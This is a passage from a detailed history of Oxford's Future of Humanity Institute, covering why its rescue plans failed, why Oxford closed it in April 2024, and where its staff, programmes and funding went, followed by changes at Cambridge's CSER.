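He had led the programme for which Open Philanthropy had just recommended new funding, and according to the 2021 recruit, it mostly came to a halt after he left.

### Why did none of the rescue plans work?

In these years, FHI's senior staff discussed several ways to save the institute. Almost everything known about these options comes from a few sentences in Ough's article, which gives no dates.

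One plan was to appoint a chief executive to take over the management from Bostrom, who would have remained director of research. This addressed Cotton-Barratt's criticisms almost exactly, and it was the only plan meant to repair the relationship with the faculty rather than leave the faculty. No public account explains why FHI dropped it. An outside candidate would have needed an exception to the hiring freeze and would have had to accept an Oxford salary. The plan also depended on Bostrom delegating, which Cotton-Barratt said he did badly.

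Staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges. The colleges govern themselves and have their own money and employees, so one could have replaced the faculty as their employer while FHI kept its connection with Oxford. Ough doesn't name a college or report any negotiations, and the idea may never have gone beyond conversation.

A move to Physics got further, with actual discussions about a transfer. Physics made some sense as a home for FHI, since most of the staff were not philosophers and Sandberg was studying the physical limits of what an advanced civilisation could achieve. FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the plan, but Ough offers no other evidence, and neither faculty has given its side in public. The physicists may instead have been put off by the institute's short contracts, heavy administrative load and reputation for being difficult. If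 the talks lasted into 2023, FHI's director was also under suspicion for much of that year.

FHI could also have left Oxford. Its governance team did so in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and Sandberg says it went on to great success, so the option was realistic. The rest of the staff hesitated because they understandably valued their association with the university, which had helped make a strange subject respectable. But that association helped FHI less each year that it could not hire, and the people most able to start again elsewhere were leaving anyway.

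For a time in 2022, an independent FHI looked easier to fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and supporter of effective altruism, was planning to fund work on the long-term future with large donations, and FHI staff were among the many people who visited his operation in the Bahamas. His business collapsed that autumn amid revelations of fraud. Ough doesn't say that Bankman-Fried had offered to fund an independent FHI, but the collapse made any plan that relied on a new donor much harder.

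FHI's leaders had already set up a charity outside the university. The Charity Commission's register entry, *FUTURE OF HUMANITY FOUNDATION*, shows that they incorporated the Future of Humanity Foundation on 25 March 2020 and registered it that November. Its purpose was to advance education, partly by supporting FHI's work, and it could make grants to individuals and organisations. Bostrom was its chair. The other trustees were Singh; Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of CSER; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety non-profit; and Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the 2018 grant for Open Philanthropy.

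With two people closely connected to major donors on its board, the Foundation could have managed FHI's money or even become its new employer. The trustees incorporated it months before the hiring freeze began, according to Ough's dating, so they probably did not intend it as a way to escape the freeze. Perhaps they only wanted a quicker way to spend money than through the faculty's accounts.

The Foundation stayed tiny. The Charity Commission lists an income of £270,351 and spending of £72,821 for the year to March 2022, the only year for which it reported. That spending was less than 2% of the £4.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had been prepared to give FHI. The researcher who joined FHI in October 2021 never heard anyone there mention the Foundation.

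No public source explains why the trustees did not use it more. It could have paid for equipment, travel or outside contractors, but could not put anyone on Oxford's payroll, and FHI's staff wanted to stay at Oxford. The Foundation stopped filing accounts after 2022. Its Companies House entry, *FUTURE OF HUMANITY FOUNDATION*, records a notice of compulsory strike-off on 12 March 2024 and its dissolution on 28 May, six weeks after FHI closed.

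## Why did Oxford close FHI in April 2024?

Oxford probably closed FHI because the institute's working relationship with the Faculty of Philosophy had broken down by 2020, and by late 2023 nobody with the power to repair it still wanted to. The university has never confirmed this or publicly given a specific reason. The only specific reason comes from Bostrom, who says Oxford told him it did not have the capacity to manage the institute.

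Two scandals in FHI's last 18 months make the closure harder to explain, but neither can have started the conflict, because the freeze on hiring and fundraising began about two years before them. In November 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and in January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email that he had written in 1996. Both got far more attention than FHI's administrative problems.

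### From the collapse of FTX to the closure

The fraud at FTX harmed the reputation of effective altruism, and FHI's with it. Ough writes that Toby Ord was apparently one of the few people in FHI's building who had been reluctant to get involved in Bankman-Fried's plans. By autumn 2022, FHI was already quiet. Its seminars were tailing off, and Sandberg mentions that it lost the ability to update its own website that year.

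On 9 January 2023 Bostrom posted a document called "Apology for an Old Email", which Sandberg shared on Twitter for him. Ough says Sandberg did so the same day, while *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* says it was two days later. Bostrom had sent the email at 23 to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in future technology, during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. In the email, he wrote that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike black people and was making a claim about average IQ. He said most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur.

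According to The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email*, Bostrom published the email himself because he had heard that someone was searching the list's archives. Ough identifies that person as Émile P. Torres, a critic and former supporter of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

Bostrom called the email disgusting and said he had first apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. But the new apology also caused offence. He reproduced the slur in full and did not explicitly apologise for what he had said about IQ. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity, and that whether genes also played a part was outside his expertise. The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, highlighted his remark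 that he still saw a place for "provocative communication". Some of FHI's staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member told Ough that it was "insensitive".

The university told The Daily Beast that it and the faculty were investigating, but that it already condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". It suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what the suspension meant for them, but the university refused to speak to them because this was a matter for the director. One former colleague described Bostrom to Ough as "an extreme stickler for rules", so he presumably did not negotiate in secret. For up to seven months, FHI had nobody who could speak for it.

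In August 2023 a representative of the university told Bostrom, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. He returned to his duties as director. By the end of the year the faculty had decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

It isn't clear when those staff found out. FHI's closing statement says that the faculty "decided" this in late 2023, while Sandberg says that it "announced" it then. Yet Lewis Hammond, the AI researcher who had described FHI as dying slowly, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who came to his desk and told him that FHI was closing down and that he would have to return his computer. Hammond told Ough that he wasn't even surprised to hear it that way.

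These accounts are easiest to reconcile if Oxford made two decisions. In late 2023 the faculty chose to let the remaining contracts run out, which could have left a shrinking institute open for some time. By March somebody had also decided to close it on a fixed date. Bostrom seems to have expected only the gradual decline. He told Ough that he had imagined the faculty would "let us bleed out" and that the closure came as a relief.

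Sandberg had enough warning to write a history of the institute, which he deposited in Oxford's research archive on 12 April, four days before the closure. In it he complains of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", referring to the Philosophy Faculty, which the archive lists as his department.

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April, while Bostrom was in an Alpine chalet working on a book. Hammond and his colleagues left Trajan House, and the university barred the other tenants from using the empty room.

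### What Oxford said, and what the papers made of it

The philosophy blog Daily Nous had to ask Oxford for an explanation, and on 18 April it added the university's answer to its post, *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Oxford said that it had taken the "difficult decision" to close FHI, praised the institute's contribution and thanked the researchers. It gave much the same statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, which printed it in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*.

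Oxford gave the Oxford Times and Ough a different statement. It said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", and that after such consideration "the decision was made" to close the institute.

The second version at least suggests an organisational reason. But Oxford didn't say which structures it had compared or why closing FHI was better than moving it, and it wrote "the decision was made" without saying who made it. A university could use the same words to explain closing a centre for almost any reason. In both versions Oxford added that its researchers elsewhere were likely to continue work in the field, so officially it had no objection to the subject.

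Bostrom told Ough that the university said it was closing FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

This exchange is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer suited both sides. Bostrom would naturally prefer a shortage of administrators to his own email as the explanation for FHI's closure. Oxford had cleared him over the email only months before, so it would have found it awkward to admit that it was closing FHI because of it.

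In a statement to The Guardian, which The Oxford Times quotes, Bostrom said that "a pressure to conform" had begun to bear down on an institute whose researchers were mostly not philosophers, and that the result was "death by bureaucracy". He thinks that Oxford managed FHI far too much, although Oxford told him that it lacked the bandwidth to manage the institute.

Oxford said little about the closure, so journalists mostly relied on either the institute's account or its critics'. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quoted FHI's closing statement at length. The Decoder relied on Sandberg's report and suggested that more effort on university politics might have prevented the closure.

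The only causes Cherwell reports for the closure are the administrative ones that Bostrom and Sandberg gave. Its headline mentions eugenics, and anyone who saw only the headline would assume that Oxford shut FHI because of its beliefs, but the article gives no evidence of this. The phrase "eugenics on steroids" is Torres's, and Cherwell also quotes Torres as calling the thinking behind FHI's work a "noxious ideology". The article also mentions the 1996 email and Bankman-Fried's arrest.

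The Oxford Times and The Guardian led with Elon Musk instead. He had funded AI research in 2015, nine years before the closure, and FHI had received part of a £1 million grant from that money. The sum was far smaller than what Open Philanthropy gave later. None of this coverage explains much about the decision, but it shows what kind of publicity FHI was bringing the university by then.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

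The table ranks six main explanations, which can overlap, from most to least supported. It separates the freeze from the closure because a cause that arose after 2020 might still help explain the closure in 2024.

| Explanation | Could it have caused the freeze in 2020? | Could it have led to the closure in 2024? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI and the faculty worked in incompatible ways | Yes | Yes, but they had coexisted for 15 years | Strong |
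| FHI managed the relationship badly | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| The faculty lacked administrative capacity | Yes | Doubtful, because FHI had shrunk | Moderate |
| Bostrom's email | No | Yes, by ending attempts at repair | Moderate |
| Links with effective altruism and FTX | FTX no, effective altruism possibly | Possibly | Weak |
| Doubts about the research | Possibly | Possibly | Weak |

Former insiders agree on little except that FHI's quick, informal habits clashed with the faculty's rules. But the clash can't be the whole explanation, since FHI survived it from 2005 until 2020. FHI's rapid growth after 2017 and its neglect of the faculty are two likely reasons the clash became intolerable.

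The evidence of neglect is good because it comes from Sandberg, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who all wanted FHI to succeed and so had reasons to leave it out. Former staff have written most of FHI's history and are probably too harsh on Oxford and too gentle on FHI, so their criticisms of FHI deserve extra weight.

An academic with links to the faculty gave Ough a more flattering account, describing FHI as a research equivalent of the SAS, the British special forces, that was "killed by paperwork". Paperwork alone doesn't seem to explain the closure, since the Global Priorities Institute faced it too and survived.

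The freeze also helps explain the closure, because it would eventually have emptied the institute anyway. The main question is why the faculty imposed the freeze and then never permanently lifted it. The two scandals can at most help explain why the faculty didn't end it permanently.

Ó hÉigeartaigh provides the best evidence that FHI's position was in doubt before either scandal. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on an online forum for effective altruists, someone asked whether Bostrom's personal controversies had contributed to the closure. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that they were unlikely to have won FHI any allies in Oxford, but that its relationship with the faculty and the university was "already highly dysfunctional". He knew this partly because, before the controversies, he had taken part in a review of FHI's position within Oxford and of "various options" for it.

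Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't say who ordered the review, what the options were or whether closure was one of them. It may be the same faculty review that another researcher remembers from early 2022. He had left FHI years before and had often criticised Bostrom, so he had no obvious motive to play down the email. His comment is strong evidence that FHI was already insecure before January 2023.

### Did the faculty simply lack the capacity?

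The shortage of capacity is the only cause that both sides mention, if Bostrom has reported Oxford's reason correctly. The shortage was a good reason to slow FHI down in 2020, when the institute was near its largest and wanted to recruit more people.

The administrative burden is a much weaker reason for closing FHI in 2024, after the freeze had shrunk the institute. A faculty office that struggled to manage FHI at its peak should have found the smaller institute easier. Perhaps the investigation of Bostrom and the failed rescue plans created so much extra work that FHI was still a burden, but nobody has said so.

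Open Philanthropy, one of FHI's donors, had also already paid for some of its administration. Over three years, a faculty that wanted to keep FHI could surely have found a way to use some of FHI's money to run it, though finding a competent Oxford administrator takes time and the faculty would still have had to recruit and supervise the person.

Oxford's next move also casts doubt on the bandwidth explanation. Ough reports that within four months of closing FHI, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty and promised "big-picture thinking" about a future in which AI helps people to flourish. So the faculty had the capacity for a new AI centre. The lab may have been much smaller and easier to run than FHI, and closing FHI may have freed the staff time for it. But even then, the faculty preferred to spend its time on something other than FHI, and a lack of bandwidth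 doesn't explain that preference.

### What the email changed

The email probably didn't cause the closure alone, but it did more damage than Oxford's denial suggests. During the suspension, FHI lost the only person the university would discuss its future with. Every rescue plan needed somebody else at Oxford to take a risk on the institute, and after January 2023 the physicists or a college would have had to take in a group whose director was under investigation for racism. Even people who thought the investigation would clear him had good reason to wait for the result.

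The dates are consistent with a link between the email and the closure. The faculty decided not to renew the contracts within a few months of clearing Bostrom, and a sceptic could say that it closed the institute because it had failed to remove the director. But a faculty that already wanted to close FHI for other reasons would also have had reason to wait until the investigation ended, because closing it sooner would have looked like a punishment.

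If Bostrom had been the only problem, Oxford could more easily have asked Ord or Sandberg to direct the institute and left Bostrom to his research. FHI's staff had discussed having someone else manage it. Oxford's decision to close the whole institute suggests that it objected to more than Bostrom's email, or that after so many years it could no longer separate FHI from him.

At a pub gathering that staff called FHI's wake, Ord said that the institute's closure had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. He is probably right. Without the email, FHI might have lasted another year or two, or even moved to another part of Oxford. But it would still have had a hostile or exhausted faculty, expiring contracts and no general permission to hire.

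### Effective altruism and FTX

A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with the movement, apparently because of personal grudges. In what Ough quotes, the employee named nobody and gave no example. Ough adds that the movement's uncompromising utilitarianism, the view that the best action is whatever does the most good overall, tends to annoy people. Some philosophers in the faculty may well have felt this way. FHI was also an obvious target after it moved into the same building as the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2021, although the freeze had already begun by then.

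The Global Priorities Institute is again the best test, because its ties to effective altruism were at least as close as FHI's. It employed William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement whom Cherwell describes as a friend of Bankman-Fried. If the faculty had wanted to punish an institute over FTX, the Global Priorities Institute was the more natural choice, but FHI closed. The comparison isn't perfect, because FTX could still have contributed to FHI's closure if FHI was less well run.

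FTX may have hurt FHI mainly by making it harder to leave Oxford. Ough writes of the faculty's reaction that "one can imagine the disgruntlement", but he doesn't quote any philosopher who expressed it.

### Doubts about the research

Some criticisms of FHI's research are serious. Carla Cremer, the former research scholar, objects that FHI divided existential risk into separate threats such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She thinks researchers should study the overall level of risk and the institutions that keep raising it. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes pandemics more likely. Researchers in this field have tended to promote remedies such as better protective equipment instead. FHI usually replied that a small institute would achieve little by taking on the deeper causes.

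Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, another research group in the field, is kinder. He thinks some of FHI's ideas about AI have dated, particularly the picture of a single system that escapes and takes over the world. But he says Bostrom and FHI backed up their fame with significant research, which he finds lacking in some better-known commentators on the same questions.

One participant in the forum discussion where Ó hÉigeartaigh commented had a different complaint. This participant sympathised with Oxford because FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, for example by proposing a British institute for biological security. Another answered that social scientists recommend policies all the time, often far more controversial ones, and doubted that Oxford would have minded this one during a pandemic. The second participant has the better argument, because a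 plan for preventing epidemics was not one of FHI's strange ideas.

None of these critics made the decision to close FHI, and no source reports that those who made it shared the critics' views. Oxford praised FHI's contribution in its statements, but a university is unlikely to criticise a centre it has just closed. The new AI lab is better evidence that Oxford accepted the general subject, at least in a more conventional form.

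But a low opinion of the research could have mattered indirectly. Faculties put up with difficult colleagues whose work they admire. If the philosophers had regarded FHI as one of the best parts of their faculty, they would probably have found the administrators and forgiven the missed procedures. This is hard to test because anyone who acted on a low opinion of the research could have said they were too busy.

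### Which records would settle it?

The faculty's minutes would be the most useful documents. Those from 2020 should show why the faculty imposed the freeze and whether it set FHI any conditions for lifting it. If FHI ignored such conditions, its management deserves most of the blame. If there were none, the staff who thought the faculty meant to throttle them would have a much stronger case. The minutes from late 2023 might show whether anyone brought up the email, FTX or the institute's reputation.

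The review that Ó hÉigeartaigh described could settle how much the email mattered. If it recommended closing FHI before January 2023, the scandal would be only a minor cause. If it recommended moving FHI to another department, and Oxford dropped that plan during Bostrom's suspension, the email would be much more important than the table suggests.

There should also be a record of why each staff member's contract could not be extended, because Oxford's rules require a department to consider alternatives before it lets a fixed-term contract expire. Those records would show whether the official reason was a lack of money, the end of a project or something else.

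It is also not publicly known whether Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund FHI in 2023, or what it told Oxford after the email became public. If it had withdrawn its support, the faculty would have had an ordinary financial reason not to renew the contracts. If it was still willing, Oxford closed an institute that had a funder, and its letters to Open Philanthropy should include its reasons. Anyone can request those letters under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers British universities, although Oxford could withhold personal information.

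## Where did FHI's programmes, people and money go?

FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left Oxford three years before FHI closed and may now be as large as FHI was at its peak. The rest of the institute dispersed, though some of its research topics continue elsewhere, mostly because individual researchers took the work with them. What happened to the unspent part of Open Philanthropy's grant is not public.

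### Why GovAI left

GovAI could leave Oxford more easily than the rest of FHI because by 2021 most of its members already worked at companies, think tanks and other universities. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, had founded GovAI in 2018 as the successor to FHI's Governance of AI Program and a research group that began at Yale in 2016.

Sandberg says the team left because it wanted to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. GovAI gave a different reason in 2021. According to its announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The university told him that he could not hold both appointments, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on this, so GovAI chose to become independent. The announcement mentions "much lower administrative overhead" only as an advantage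 the team had considered before, and it doesn't mention the hiring freeze.

Neither account is neutral. In 2021 GovAI had good reason to be tactful, because Toby Ord, Ben Garfinkel and three other people from FHI still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation. Sandberg wrote in 2024, just after the faculty closed his institute. GovAI probably left when it did because of the DeepMind offer and found leaving attractive because of the freeze. But Sandberg's account leaves out the immediate obstacle, a university decision about a second job that had little to do with slow paperwork. Many universities would hesitate to let someone direct a centre that studies AI regulation while working for an AI company.

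One reader of the announcement had the same worry and asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies if an employee of DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, helped to lead it. GovAI replied that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia, and that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions.

The announcement had described Dafoe as a future co-leader. By the time GovAI relaunched, he was its president, advising the organisation and collaborating on research, and Garfinkel was acting director. GovAI has not said publicly whether the criticism was related to this change.

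### What GovAI became

GovAI was not a separate legal entity at first, so the Centre for Effective Altruism temporarily acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving money and taking legal responsibility on its behalf. GovAI's staff had a new employer but stayed in Trajan House with FHI. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled database, now lists GovAI as a company limited by guarantee, a common legal form for British non-profits that has members instead of shareholders.

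GovAI kept FHI's main donor, Open Philanthropy. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* puts Open Philanthropy's support up to July 2022 at nearly $3 million, compared with more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy had provided roughly 80% of the combined total. Leaving the university freed GovAI from the faculty's control over hiring, but losing Open Philanthropy's support could still have badly damaged it.

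More recent figures for GovAI's size and budget are less reliable. Longterm Wiki lists 40–45 staff in 2025, revenue of $5.7 million in 2024 and annual expenses of $919,661. GovAI could hardly employ that many people for a full year on $919,661, so at least one figure must be wrong or refer to a different period.

The organisation's annual report for 2025 is a better guide, although it is partly promotional. GovAI (2026) states that the research team grew from 11 to 17 people that year. A record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship, which ran in London and, for the first time, in Washington. Former participants went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. GovAI also has a new office in London and planned to expand in Washington during 2026.

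Its research is much more practical than most of FHI's was. A 2025 report compares the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. It finds the totals similar, which suggests that American companies have a reason other than cost for building in the Emirates. Other researchers examined how outsiders could check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies.

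Luca Righetti's report on bioterrorism is closer to FHI's old interests. It considers what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks. Righetti estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, or 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and arrived at similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain.

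GovAI's research in 2026 has included a survey of 185 officials about their use of AI at work and analysis of a possible "intelligence explosion" that would compress years of technical progress into months. The intelligence explosion research could easily have been an FHI project, while the survey would have been an odd one for FHI but suits an organisation that aims to help governments and companies make decisions.

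GovAI's growth since 2021 is some evidence that Oxford had been holding the team back. It isn't conclusive, because governments and companies also became far more interested in AI during those years, so almost any competent group in the field would have found more work and donors. But a team inside FHI could not have expanded as GovAI did to meet that interest. In 2025 alone, GovAI added more researchers than a centre under a general hiring freeze could have expected to hire.

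### The work that stayed at Oxford

Work on AI governance continued at Oxford after GovAI left. The Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI its first funding, now has an AI Governance Initiative. Ord moved to the school to work on AI governance, and GovAI lists him as a senior researcher there and a member of GovAI's board. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator who once repaired FHI's relations with the faculty, is also on the board.

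Robert Trager is an even closer link between the two organisations. The acknowledgments in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, list him as co-director of the Oxford initiative and GovAI's lead on international governance. He is also a senior research fellow at Oxford's school of government.

Oxford lets one of its researchers hold a position at GovAI, although it would not let Dafoe combine his post with one at DeepMind, possibly because DeepMind is a company. Oxford still employs people who work on the governance of advanced AI, some with close ties to FHI.

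### Where the senior researchers went

The researchers who shaped FHI did not stay together. Ough, writing in November 2024, is the source for most of the later jobs in this table.

| Person | Main work at FHI | After FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Directed the institute; existential risk and AI | Macrostrategy Research Initiative |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk | Oxford Martin School |
| Anders Sandberg | Limits of advanced civilisations, human enhancement | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research |
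| Stuart Armstrong | Technical AI safety | Co-founder and chief mathematician of a start-up that works on safe AI |
| Eric Drexler | Nanotechnology and the design of AI systems | Continues to work on AI governance and strategy |

Bostrom's new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, takes its name from a term that became common at FHI in its later years. He defines macrostrategy as the study of how present-day actions may connect to long-term outcomes for humanity. His colleagues registered the organisation as a company in August 2023, with Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI for some years, as its director. Bostrom is principal researcher. FHI's staff had once proposed roughly this arrangement for Oxford, with Bostrom doing research and somebody else managing.

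The university cleared Bostrom over his email in the same month, August 2023. The new company therefore existed before the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, so he or his colleagues had probably begun preparing to work outside Oxford while he was still suspended. The company has had a lower profile than FHI did. It apparently had no website when FHI closed, and Ough doesn't mention it in his long article about the institute.

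Bostrom told Ough that *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about a future in which advanced AI has gone well, might be his last, because books take years and he thinks there is little time before AI matches human abilities. Sandberg moved to the Mimir Center, a new institute for research on the long-term future. His unfinished book, *Grand Futures*, tries to work out the physical limits of what any civilisation could achieve.

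### Which programmes survived?

FHI had always intended others to take over the subjects it worked on. Sandberg describes a cycle in which the institute took up a neglected topic, showed that researchers could make progress on it, and then moved on to the next. A group blog that FHI helped to start in 2006 led to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Research on automation by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, known for the claim that 47% of jobs might be at risk, grew into an Oxford Martin programme on the future of work. In both cases FHI could still start something else, but when GovAI left, the freeze prevented FHI from replacing it.

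GovAI is a partial successor to FHI's Research Scholars Programme. It also calls some of its junior staff research scholars, and in 2025 it recruited 11 and gave three former scholars more permanent jobs. But its scholars work on AI governance, whereas FHI's had two years to explore almost any question about humanity's future, including topics outside GovAI's scope, such as the ethics of population growth.

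The biosecurity programme is harder to trace. Its staff had studied how to identify the laboratory that made an engineered virus, and how to handle research that could help an attacker if it became public. They had also taken part in meetings on the UN convention that bans biological weapons. Neither Sandberg nor Ough names an organisation that took over the team. GovAI covers the part of biosecurity that involves AI, as Righetti's report shows, but nothing suggests that it absorbed FHI's programme.

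When the institute closed, its programme on digital minds was still early in the cycle that Sandberg describes. Robert Long led the programme, which studied whether AI systems could be conscious and how people should treat them if they were. In 2023 Long, Patrick Butlin and several other researchers published a method for assessing AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness. Bostrom and Carl Shulman had also written proposals for a society with both people and digital minds. Ough says that FHI "seeded" work in this area but doesn't say who continued it.

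### What happened to the unspent money?

The main unanswered question is where the unspent balance of the £13.3 million award from 2018 went. Sandberg explains only why FHI could not spend a large part of the award, and Ough's article doesn't discuss the balance.

GovAI probably did not take a share of the grant when it left FHI. It said in 2021 that it was fundraising, and Open Philanthropy then supported it separately. The Future of Humanity Foundation, a charity that Bostrom chaired, is also unlikely to have received the money, because its reported income was tiny compared with the grant.

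Whatever part of the grant reached Oxford presumably helped pay FHI's remaining staff after 2020, so less of it was probably left in April 2024 than when the freeze began. Oxford could have returned the remainder or, with the donor's agreement, spent it on other research. No public account shows which happened.

### What nobody replaced

FHI brought together people working on very different subjects, while its successors mostly work on one subject each. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, represented FHI at a meeting on biological weapons in 2017. He later worked with Sandberg, Drexler and the biologist Michael Bonsall on a paper about the timing of major steps in evolution, which concluded that intelligent life is probably rare in the universe. That group would probably not have formed at GovAI, which has no reason to employ a nanotechnology expert or to let a biosecurity researcher study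 extraterrestrial life.

FHI's researchers were also unusual in not having to teach and, later, in facing little pressure to publish in journals. FHI held very few planning meetings. GovAI's staff don't teach undergraduates either, but they work in defined research areas, and GovAI aims to be useful to governments and companies. Sandberg concedes that many of FHI's successors are not much like FHI.

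One former member told Sandberg that nobody could recreate the institute by copying its structure, because it depended on rare people and a particular culture. The member compared such an attempt to a cargo cult, which imitates the outward form without understanding why it worked. That may be true, but it also flatters the people who were there. Another institute could copy FHI's short contracts and freedom from teaching, and FHI needed years of flexible funding before it could offer them to many people.

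### Should research institutes have limited lives?

Sandberg finds some consolation in the closure. He writes that "FHI did not live past its time", and warns that old organisations can forget their purpose and use up resources that new ones need. In a more personal reflection, he passes on a friend's suggestion that every organisation should close after 20 years and that people should then recreate the ones that are still useful. According to Bostrom's website, so many people now support this kind of work that FHI "has basically served out its purpose".

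Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose resignation letter had criticised Bostrom's management, told Ough that "the world has lost somewhere special". Sandberg partly agrees: he thinks FHI could have achieved far more, and he writes in the same personal reflection that it closed before its time. These views are compatible because an institute can avoid becoming stale by closing early and still lose years of good work.

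Bostrom's argument is convincing for AI governance, which no longer needs FHI because several other organisations now work on it. It is weaker for FHI as a whole, which specialised in taking up subjects before other people considered them respectable. The success of its old subjects doesn't show that anyone is looking for new ones, and the digital minds programme suggests that FHI could still find them in its last years.

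A fixed lifespan would also have drawbacks. Senior academics would be reluctant to give up permanent jobs for an institute that was about to close, and donors might lose interest in its final years. But staff could plan for the closure and find new homes for their programmes in time. Under the friend's rule, FHI would have closed in 2025, only a year later than it did. Everyone would have known the date for two decades, and somebody would have had to consider whether to start it again.

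## How has CSER changed, and what happened to its AI work?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) still counts AI among its subjects, but by September 2025 most of the people who had led its AI work were at Cambridge's other centre, CFI. The two centres had long shared a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), and its leaders continued it at CFI after leaving CSER's staff. By then CSER had also begun studying climate change, food, pandemics, volcanoes and the collapse of past societies.

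CSER has had three directors since the start of 2023, one of whom left a five-year post after 18 months. Most of the evidence about these changes comes from CSER's own reports and web pages, or from its funders. The main exception is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's fairly candid writing about running the centre, although he says he is not free to discuss all of it.

### Who decided what CSER would study?

Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's executive director when it hired its first researchers, but he did not control its direction. In comments he wrote after FHI closed, he says he took the job somewhat reluctantly, because Bostrom encouraged him to. CSER already had a board of professors, most of whom had little involvement in the field and saw it quite differently from him. He was nowhere near being a professor, so he could not have the kind of authority at Cambridge that Bostrom had at FHI. The founder who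 agreed with him most, whom he doesn't name, had chosen a hands-off role.

In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh realised how much this might limit him and talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay. He now thinks that if he had wanted to carry out his own ideas, he should have become a professor first and then started something smaller. At CSER he was carrying out "a shared vision in which my influence was one of many". He says the centre is quite different from the one he would have built, probably better in some ways and perhaps worse in others.

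This is one person's memory, and the professors have not given theirs, but it helps explain why CSER never became mainly an AI centre. FHI shifted to AI because the book its director was writing became a book about AI. Nobody at CSER had the power to redirect the whole centre in that way, not even an executive director who cared a great deal about AI.

Catherine Rhodes, who worked on the governance of biotechnology, also served as executive director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later returned as interim director. The centre's advisory board remained a mixed group. Its 15 listed members in January 2025 included Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, two of the founders, as well as the conservation biologist William Sutherland and the former British defence secretary Des Browne.

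### From technology to volcanoes and Rome

CSER's first large project was about extreme risks from technology, but the environment became a major subject early on. The *Six Month Report* (2018) covers November 2017 to May 2018, when CSER's researchers published 17 papers and a book. It highlights landmark publications on environmental risk, the malicious use of AI, and bioengineering.

Two years later CSER's range was wider. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, written in February 2020, describes four research areas: biological risks, the global environment, AI, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. Some of the papers in it had little to do with AI. One used equations to model how the Western Roman Empire's army, territory and coinage affected each other, and concluded that the best way to prevent the empire's decline would have been to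 stop debasing the coins and to shrink both the army and the territory under Marcus Aurelius.

To help the whole field, researchers also built a bibliography of existential risk that they could update every month. They used volunteers and machine learning to decide which publications were relevant. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts.

CSER's recruitment broadened it further. Three of the four recruits it announced in that report came to work on *A Science of Global Risk*, a second project funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. One, Lara Mani, had developed video games for her doctorate to teach people in the Eastern Caribbean about volcanoes. Another was a molecular biologist who would work on public policy, and the third would assist Rees. Only the fourth recruit, the computer scientist John Burden, came to study AI. CSER was also recruiting up to four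 more researchers "from any relevant field", on a grant that ran until August 2024. Hiring this way would probably have made CSER more varied even if nobody had planned it.

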